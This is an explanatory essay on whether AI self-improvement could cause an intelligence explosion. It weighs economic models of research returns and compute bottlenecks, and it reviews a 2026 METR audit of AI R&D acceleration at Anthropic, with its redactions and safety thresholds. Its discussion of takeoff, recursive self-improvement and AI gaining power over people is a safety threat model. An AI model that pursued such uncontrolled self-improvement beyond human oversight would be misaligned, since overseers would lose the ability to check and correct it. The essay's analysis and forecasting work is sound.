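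Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He sees no reason for AI to be an exception, and points out that the research needed to keep doubling the capacity of computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

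Believers in a fast takeoff accept these figures but dispute what follows from them. In the model built around r, ideas keep getting harder to find, and an explosion happens if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Over those 43 years, research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, without waiting for factories, those 21 doublings would have been far more than enough to keep growth accelerating. We therefore can't tell from falling productivity alone whether self-improvement will stall.

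Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he asks what is supposed to grow. He mentions a claim that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. That number is what you get if you assume that intelligence doubled every two years, as computer hardware did. Anyone who makes such a claim should explain what it means to be 33 million times more intelligent, and why the next thousandfold increase would give an AI power over people when the previous ones did not.

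Ord has a similar worry about how progress is measured. Chess players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a machine stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100 percent.

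Proponents of rapid takeoff can avoid some objections by talking about results instead of intelligence, such as how long an AI takes to do a year's worth of today's research. This makes their claim testable but also more modest, because a machine could do a year's research in a week and still be unable to take over the world.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades, as people worked out how to use them. They argue that even if AI research keeps advancing, a new method still has to become a reliable product, and then businesses and institutions have to reorganise themselves around it.

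Self-driving cars are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. According to Transformer, the cars followed a development path similar to AlphaZero's, learning from repeated practice, but took decades instead of hours. Cars have to practise on real roads, where safety limits how quickly they can try something, fail and try again, while a chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most work that matters to be more like driving than chess.

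Davidson again answers that better learning would need less practice. Yudkowsky, whose answer is more fundamental, has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Every delay that holds up self-driving cars, including regulation, insurance and public caution, applies to a product meant for sale. None of these delays slows an AI company that uses a model on its own computers to design the next one.

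Both sides could therefore be right about the part of the world they describe. Hospitals and factories might take twenty years to absorb AI while the systems inside a few companies improve very quickly. The economic figures would look normal throughout, as Yudkowsky predicted and as Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect, so finding out which of them is right requires evidence from inside the companies.

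## Whether computing power and harder problems limit self-improvement

Researchers inside an AI company don't need a customer or regulator to approve the next step, but they usually need chips to train a model and find out whether an idea works. Suppose a company has a million research chips and a thousand researchers, or a thousand chips per researcher. If it adds a million AI researchers, there is only about one chip per researcher. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models as separate uses of computing power, and a shortage for any of them could slow progress.

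Good thinking can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. A researcher with few chips can choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early. People who expect a software intelligence explosion think these savings can make up for much of the shortage, while sceptics think they will soon be exhausted.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question, the constant-elasticity production function:

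Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the speed of research, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and *a* is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula takes a kind of average of the two inputs, which stays close to the scarcer one when σ is low and follows the more plentiful one when σ is high. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

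In this example, computing power and research labour have equal weights, and labour rises from 1 to 100 while computing power stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Infinitely many researchers would only raise this to 2. At σ = 1, the speedup is the square root of 100, which is 10. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and the speedup is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

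| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

Most of the dispute is over the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however many AIs work on it and however clever they are. There is no such limit if the elasticity is above 1, because the two are then substitutes.

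The weight on computing power gets less attention but also matters a good deal. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power. If the weight is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a company keeps its costs down, it will use more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response reveals the elasticity:

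ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

In this equation, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that AI had not yet done any of the companies' research.

The first version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between computing power and labor. When the price of computing fell by 1 percent relative to wages, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

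The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it. Wages double, and an AI company spends a growing share of its budget on chips. Computing got cheaper and the company shifted its spending towards it, as we would expect if chips can replace people. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, while wages have only doubled. The company is spending more on experiments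 even though they have become more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that it can't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on a guess about how companies divide their chips. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the estimate mostly reflects how staff numbers changed as models grew. They say it could be badly wrong.

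To work out what each answer would mean for an intelligence explosion, they use an equation for the growth of software efficiency, A:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder, and λ describes the gain from more research at once. The returns to research, r, equal λ/(1 − φ). If φ is below 1, their conditions for an explosion on fixed chips come to this:

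- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − a) must be above 1, so with a weight of two-thirds on computing power, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough.

If σ is below 1, an explosion would require φ above 1. A fixed team of humans could then eventually cause one without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### The re-estimate

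These conditions assume that better software gives a company more AI researchers but no more experiments. Later, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill considered what happens if better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. The effective price of computing would then have fallen faster than chip prices, and the first version of the model would have understated the fall. Assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, he got a new estimate of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. He cautioned that algorithmic efficiency is hard to observe. The second version's result didn't change, because better algorithms make research computing and training computing more effective by the same proportion.

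This moves the estimate for the better-measured version from substitutes to complements, but the usual 95 percent range, about 0.69 to 1.09, includes both. With equal weights, the lower end implies a ceiling of less than five times the current speed, and the upper end implies no ceiling. Four companies are also too few for much confidence in the standard error.

The equation in Whitfill's comment also appears to omit a term. It adjusts the price of computing for better algorithms but not the quantity companies used. If all the trends were steady, correcting this would raise the estimate to roughly 1.5, which would make the inputs substitutes again.

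Even if 0.89 is right, it supports the sceptics less than it seems to. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together. Doubling both doubles the speed of research at any elasticity, so the limit on research speed keeps rising and an explosion again requires only that r be above 1. Whitfill points out that when σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits research. It is therefore more useful to ask how quickly the compute needed for experiments falls.

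### Davidson's reply and the sceptics' answers

Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, and that value would limit AI progress to five or six times its current speed. By Davidson's account, economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. He thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

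One of Davidson's reasons is that the industrial estimates are weak evidence about such extreme cases. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. With equal weights on labour and capital, doubling labour raises output by 33 percent at σ = 0.5, by 41 percent at σ = 1 and by 46 percent at σ = 2. These differences are hard to detect in messy data, but with 100 times the labour, output is multiplied by about 2, 10 and 30 respectively. A sceptic can reply that Davidson's own range, which rests largely on conversations with AI researchers, has the same problem.

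Davidson also points out that the industrial figures reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. If that is right, an elasticity of 0.7 is too low, because it limits the speed-up to about five times. But the survey was small and its answers were guesses. Sceptics can also accept that better judgment would bring a large gain, while expecting further gains to run out once researchers are choosing nearly the best experiments.

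Davidson's third argument is that a low ceiling is implausible given what unlimited researchers could do. They could shrink experiments, abandon bad ones early, improve every layer of the software and think of new designs. He finds a top speed below 10 times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low top speed, and he thinks that position is worth exploring. Each way of saving computing has a limit, because a company can't save more than it now wastes.

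The argument that experiments will need less computing power is harder for sceptics to answer. They can say that the experiments that matter are close to the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that the world could run far fewer such experiments at the end of the past decade than at the start, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he says it didn't. This is good evidence against the extreme version of the objection, in which thinking can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker evidence against a moderate version, because research staff and total computing power both grew greatly over the same decade and may have hidden a slowdown. A software intelligence explosion would not have that growth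 in computing power, because the stock of chips would stay the same.

Davidson adds that AI can improve in several ways, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives this some support. It contrasts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, with improvements to prompts and to the software around a model. Pre-training is hard for AI agents to improve because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive, but they can try thousands of prompts cheaply. However, as Ord argues, the improvements that are cheap to test may also produce less progress.

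Finally, economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms eventually reorganise to use whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. He notes that, in principle, enough AIs could do an experiment's calculations mentally, so that thinking replaced computing entirely. This toy example is a poor one because the AIs' thinking also runs on chips, and working through a neural network by thinking about it would take far more computing power than running it.

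Davidson concludes that the limit probably wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion early on but could well stop it later. An elasticity of 0.83 gives a speed of 6 instead of 10 with 100 times the research labour, and 24 instead of 1,000 with a million times the labour. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, in less than a year, better software alone could have the effect of 100,000 times more training compute. He calls these numbers very tentative. The lower end of his range is close to what many sceptics would say.

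### Harder problems

A ceiling on the speed of research matters much more because each improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose r is 1.4 and AI research has reached its top speed. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 1.64 times as long as the last, because it requires that much more research. If the first doubling takes a week, five take about four months, and ten take more than four years. If the speed of research had kept rising in step with efficiency, all ten would have taken about five weeks.

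The eighteenfold figure for computer chips that Thorstad cites comes from the economists Jones, Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they concluded that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who looked for the same pattern in AI. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

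Even if each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, r is below 1 only if it takes more than twice as much. Garicano and Imas's finding therefore counts against an explosion only to the extent that the research needed is rising quickly, and Smith's summary doesn't give the rate.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort. AI companies have bid up researchers' pay and bought chips for many purposes, so the dollar cost of progress could rise faster than the amount of research required. An index of AI ability also measures something different from software efficiency. If each additional point on the index required a larger efficiency improvement than the last, it would cost more even if improving efficiency had not become harder.

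Figures from Ho and Whitfill allow a more direct calculation of r. They estimate that after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 130 percent a year and its staff at 85 percent. If computing is given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew at about 115 percent a year. Software efficiency in language models grew at about 110 percent a year, and dividing 110 by 115 gives an r of about 0.96. This is lower than their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which they get by counting published papers. It also leaves out research done outside OpenAI, which they think grew more slowly, so including that research would raise r.

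All of these values are too low for an explosion if σ is 1 and chips are fixed, since r would have to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill reach the same conclusion by dividing each estimate by three. Forethought also starts by assuming that σ is 1, but describes the returns as comfortably high enough. So the two sides can disagree about an explosion even when they agree about σ. If the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers, there is no need to divide by three, and the values range from just below the threshold of 1 to well above it.

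Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic than any of them. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he writes that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains shrink quickly on harder ones. If this holds for AI research, λ is well below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used. But his evidence comes from today's models, and many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's most famous result in mathematics.

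### Experiments that could decide it

Researchers can't determine the elasticity from past spending, because wages, chip prices, staff numbers and model sizes all changed together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they improve the software. AI agents make a much larger version of this experiment possible, because a company can run 100 times as many copies of an AI for a month but can't hire 100 times as many people for that long.

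Such an experiment would need at least four groups of teams. The first would have a standard number of AI researchers and a standard budget for experiments. The second would have 100 times as many AI researchers, the third would have 100 times the budget, and the fourth would have both. With equal weights, the second group should make about 2 times as much progress as the first if σ is 0.5, 10 times as much if it is 1, and 30 times as much if it is 2. Evaluators could estimate the weight on computing power by comparing the second group with the third, and use the fourth to measure how much effort the teams waste by duplicating one another's work. The chips that run the AI researchers would have to come from a separate budget, so that running them didn't reduce the budget for experiments.

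A separate team would then have to test the best methods from each group on models much larger than the groups could train. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments can replace large ones and computing power is less of a bottleneck. If they often fail in large runs, the second group's apparent progress would shrink in the final test.

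The experiment could distinguish 0.5 from 1 fairly easily, but it would have more trouble distinguishing 0.83 from 1, where the predictions are 6 and 10. Davidson thinks the answer lies in that range. Repeating the experiment every year with newer models would show whether smarter researchers need fewer experiments, as he expects. The final test would also be very expensive, because Ho and Whitfill note that testing a method at the largest scale takes enough computing power for a full training run. Very few organisations could do it, and most of them are the companies whose progress is in question.

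## What measurements inside AI companies show

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, one of those companies, Anthropic, opened its internal records to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether a bottleneck was about to end it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

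According to a summary by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the assessment was closer to an audit of Anthropic's records than to an independent test of its AI.

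### The index behind the estimate

Measuring progress over several years takes a common scale, because old models fail almost everything on a hard test and new models get nearly full marks on an easy one. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to notes by hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how able each model is and how difficult each test is at the same time. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is:

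score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty matches its ability. With *s* at 0.1 and two invented tests, the formula gives:

| Model's ability | Score on a test of difficulty 140 | Score on a test of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
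| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |

The method infers a model's ability from its test scores, so it can place a model on the scale using results from only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its points are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

To look for an acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the index before a chosen date and another after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR found that ratio for Anthropic, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic progressed about twice as fast after the date as before it.

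The interval understates the uncertainty in the result. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out uncertainty about the scale. Raising the score on a hard test from 12 to 50 percent takes a large gain in ability if the tasks vary widely in difficulty, but only a small one if they are all about equally hard. In the formula, doubling *s* to 0.2 would halve the gain from 20 points to 10. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

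The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The unreleased models make it harder to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old rate. However, they cover only a few months.

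Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before October 2025. If its earlier progress had been a fifth faster, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 1.6. A company that falls behind its rivals and then catches up will show a sharp acceleration even if the industry has not sped up. This seriously limits how much the result can add to the takeoff debate, which is about AI progress in general, because METR had this kind of access to only one company.

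Finally, the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Choosing which experiment to run, or recognising that a promising result will not hold up in a larger model, is much harder to score. If AI is improving more slowly at those things, the index overstates progress in the skills that Lambert and others expect to limit research. METR also says the error could be in the other direction, because some growth rates had recently risen again and growth in the index had at times understated the models' practical effects.

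### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started increasing its training compute faster. It thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its subjective guess was about 80 percent.

The guess applies to the increase in speed, so it gives AI a smaller share of the progress itself. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate, 80 percent of the increase is 0.8. Without AI, it would still be moving at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI is therefore speeding it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives:

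| Current speed compared with the old rate | Speed without AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

The last column is the relevant one for recursive self-improvement, but it is the least certain because it combines a rough measurement with a guess. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Both could be right, because more researchers with better tools would do more than either change alone. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between AI and hiring.

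### What staff and code counts add

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate from a few months earlier with an older model, Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

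Even if the polls were accurate, they would not conflict with METR's estimate, because faster employees still have to wait for chips. In the previous section's production formula, with an elasticity of 1 and two-thirds of the weight on computing power, the speed of research grows with the cube root of research labour. Six times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and 12 times the labour makes it about 2.3 times as fast. Employees could therefore double their productivity in a few months and speed up the company's research by only about a quarter.

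The amount of code is easier to count but hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, but the company suspected the true gain was somewhat lower.

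Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose coding used to take a third of the time, the split has not changed, and total output depends on both parts as in the formula with an elasticity of 1. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding took half the time, research output rises 2.8 times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a more careful argument of this kind and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output in every model considered. Kwa had to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when a machine can write unlimited amounts, and colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

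In May, METR (2026) had already found problems with Anthropic's use of staff surveys when it reviewed the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed because of other evidence, but thought the report did not establish this. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The November assessment was much better evidence because METR could compare what employees believed with scores and spending records.

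### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't make the same comparison. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where the removals affected its conclusions, and it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement much more than is ideal.

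Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable if the removed pages explain which methods worked. But a company would also make this argument to protect its trade secrets, and only people who have seen the pages can judge how strong it is.

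Thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR's staff reached their conclusion after seeing all of it. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to make sense of it as a whole. Outsiders should give METR's judgement some extra weight because it saw the hidden evidence, but they can't assume that all of that evidence supports the same conclusion.

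Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research had doubled in speed, but regulators might not. This makes METR's independence more important. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

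Anthropic's own reports show why an outside check was useful. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, Brinsa writes, had a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it conceded that the factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was therefore technically defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

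This affects how Anthropic applies its safety rules. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment. She thought Anthropic appeared to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

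### Bottlenecks and work without people

Before the assessment, METR would have found a large acceleration surprising. Ideas get harder to find, so a company that speeds up without faster growth in training compute has to increase some other input very quickly. METR now thinks that input is probably AI labour.

METR looked for limits that might stop further progress within 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments has already made extra AI labour useless. It is much weaker evidence about whether a limit would appear at, say, five times the old speed, because Anthropic has not reached that speed. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so it had little confidence in its final conclusion. Anthropic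 removed the analysis from the public version.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. There were some signs that AI working entirely alone would soon contribute more, including in some parts of model training. McCandlish said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

Anthropic's figures fit this description. In September, it said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. "Leading" still means working under human supervision. Naam points out that, on the same chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

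OpenAI has published data on how often its models complete research tasks without human help, which Naam uses to argue that automated research is further off than test scores suggest. The models completed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes 86 percent of the time. The longest tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam compares this with the roughly four hours he would expect for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on standard coding tests, based on its score on Epoch's index. The *AI 2027* scenario forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, or 44 times the OpenAI figure.

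He acknowledges that the tasks are not the same, and a messy request from a colleague is bound to be harder than a well-written test. Even a high success rate on short tasks can mean a low one over a full day. Eight hours of work contains 32 quarter-hour tasks. If each succeeds 86 percent of the time and one failure ruins the whole, an AI working alone would finish the day's work less than 1 percent of the time. An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes would do much better, so its success rate depends heavily on how often it can recover without human help.

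OpenAI's July results also showed little improvement over the average for the first seven months of the year, though the company's models were getting better on other measures. This is the best evidence in Naam's favour, because a closing loop should reduce the need for people.

### A faster pace or a growing one

An intelligence explosion would need gains that keep compounding, but a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. If coding agents have removed most of the delay between having an idea and testing it, as one of Anthropic's researchers described, progress would be permanently faster, but even better agents could not remove the same delay again.

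*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models both how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. METR treats these as separate questions in its note on the paper. Naam said in September that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain the acceleration.

In terms of the number *k* from Yudkowsky's reactor, a loop that only just sustains itself has a *k* of 1, so Naam's would have a *k* of between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement worth 100 points would lead to another 10 to 20, then another 1 to 4, and the total would level off at between 111 and 125. AI would help improve itself, but most of the progress would still come from people and extra chips.

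METR's estimate makes a very weak loop harder to believe in, but it does not refute Naam's estimate. If AI contributes 0.8 to a current speed of 2, then 40 percent of Anthropic's progress depends on it. That 40 percent is the effect of having all of today's AI instead of none, whereas the loop's ability to sustain itself depends on how much the *next* improvement adds, which could be a great deal or almost nothing. Most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, which OpenAI's measure of unaided work would miss. Naam's figures are better evidence about how soon AI could do research without people than about how much it already helps.

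He draws a similar distinction. He thinks AI has clearly made researchers more productive, and that powerful models can already train and improve smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence yet of AI improving itself more independently than that, though he mentions strong claims by the Chinese company Alibaba. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but with diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough.

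A total can also accelerate without any feedback, as Todd shows with revenue figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster only because Anthropic became a larger part of it. An index built from many skills could accelerate in the same way if the fastest-improving skills came to dominate the tests.

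### How forecasters reacted

The assessment persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to thezvi, who found the surprise hard to understand. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. But METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

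Thezvi calculates that progress is running several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that new bottlenecks could appear. *AI 2040*, a related project, had already said before November that events were following *AI 2027* more closely than expected. Naam disputes this, citing OpenAI's figures.

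Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by extending Anthropic's data on who leads its research. He expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The data fit a wide range of dates. A straight line from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August reaches 90 percent towards the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a new technology spreads, reaches 90 percent by early 2027 when drawn through the same two points. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to hand over, and people would still be supervising the work at 90 percent.

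The reaction is easiest to justify for people who had thought AI was barely affecting research. Someone who already expected a doubling but doubted it would lead to another has learned much less.

### Readings that would show compounding

The most direct test is to repeat METR's measurement and see whether the rate keeps rising. Suppose Anthropic's index is now gaining 30 points a year, twice the old rate. If the doubling was a one-time gain, the index will keep gaining 30 points a year. In a moderate feedback loop, each further 30 points might raise the annual gain by 15 points, and in a strong loop, each might double it.

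| Further progress | One-time gain | Moderate loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 points | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| Next 30 points | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Next 30 points | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The three possibilities are hard to tell apart for most of the first year, especially with an index whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. The differences become clear in the second year. A reading of about 2 in October 2027 would favour a one-time gain, and a reading of 4 or more would be strong evidence of compounding. By then, the strong loop would also be reaching the limit set by Ord's minimum generation time, because it would be gaining 30 points in two months and a large training run often takes longer than that.

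A higher reading would mean little if Anthropic had also started buying chips or hiring researchers much faster, so METR would have to separate those causes again. The same measurements from OpenAI and Google would help, because a slow start at Anthropic could not explain a speedup at all three companies.

The amount of work AI does without human help should also increase before a loop can run by itself. OpenAI's 15-minute figure would have to rise to days, and Anthropic's count of tasks completed autonomously would have to rise above zero. If those numbers did not change while the index kept accelerating, people would still be part of the loop, and their working hours would limit its speed.

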